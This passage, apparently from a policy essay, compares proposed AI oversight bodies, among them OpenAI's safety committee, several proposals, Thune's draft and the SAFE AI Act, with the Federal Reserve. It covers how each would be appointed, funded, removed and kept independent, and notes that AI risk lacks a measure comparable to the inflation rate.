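| Federal Reserve | Broad goals set by Congress | President and Senate appoint governors; removal only for cause | Congress, by changing the law | Nothing in monetary policy; it sets interest rates | Monthly inflation and employment figures |
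| OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's mission alone | The nonprofit's board | Unclear, as the full terms are unpublished | OpenAI's releases | Annual company report; two attorneys general |
| Hassabis's body | Low cyber, biological and deception risks | Unsettled | Federal supervisor | Nothing at first; later, US releases | Unsettled |
| Thomas's body | Prevention of catastrophic risks | Its own board, subject to a veto on new members | Supervisor, then courts | Release and internal use | Examinations by the supervisor |
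| Gadinis's standards board | Sound safety procedures | Regulators could veto members, as in accounting | Nobody, on the accounting model | Nothing directly | Auditors' reports on companies |
| Thune's draft | Prevention of catastrophic risks | The president controls the officials | President; courts | Releases | Courts |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by government | The president controls the officials | President | Releases, internal use and fast capability growth | Unsettled |

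Thune's draft and the SAFE AI Act give officials the most direct power but not the Federal Reserve's protection from removal. They also let officials who answer to one person block a model, whereas the Fed's twelve voters have staggered terms and are not all chosen by the same person. Sanders's cabinet agency would have the same two weaknesses. Caputo notes that the Fed also funds itself with interest on the securities it holds, while an ordinary department depends on Congress for its budget.

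Thomas's body would have staggered terms and its own income, but a presidential appointee would have to approve each new rule, whereas the Fed can raise interest rates without anyone's approval. Hassabis's body would begin without compulsory authority, and the companies it tests would fund it. Gadinis's standards board may be the hardest for a president to control, but it could not stop a release unless a legislature or regulator made its standards binding.

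OpenAI's committee can act without government approval and has done so at least twice. It lacks independent sources of information and money, and neither the Delaware summary nor the critics' list of commitments mentions fixed terms for its members or limits on removing them. A company that wanted a conservative delegate could provide all of these without an act of Congress.

None of these designs has an equivalent of the inflation rate. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that models soon master the standard tests, that evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. No design in the table specifies how much more weight its members should give to harm than the public does. Any deliberate bias would have to come from the choice of members, and in most of the designs that choice belongs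 to a president, a company's own board or a vote in which the industry has a veto.
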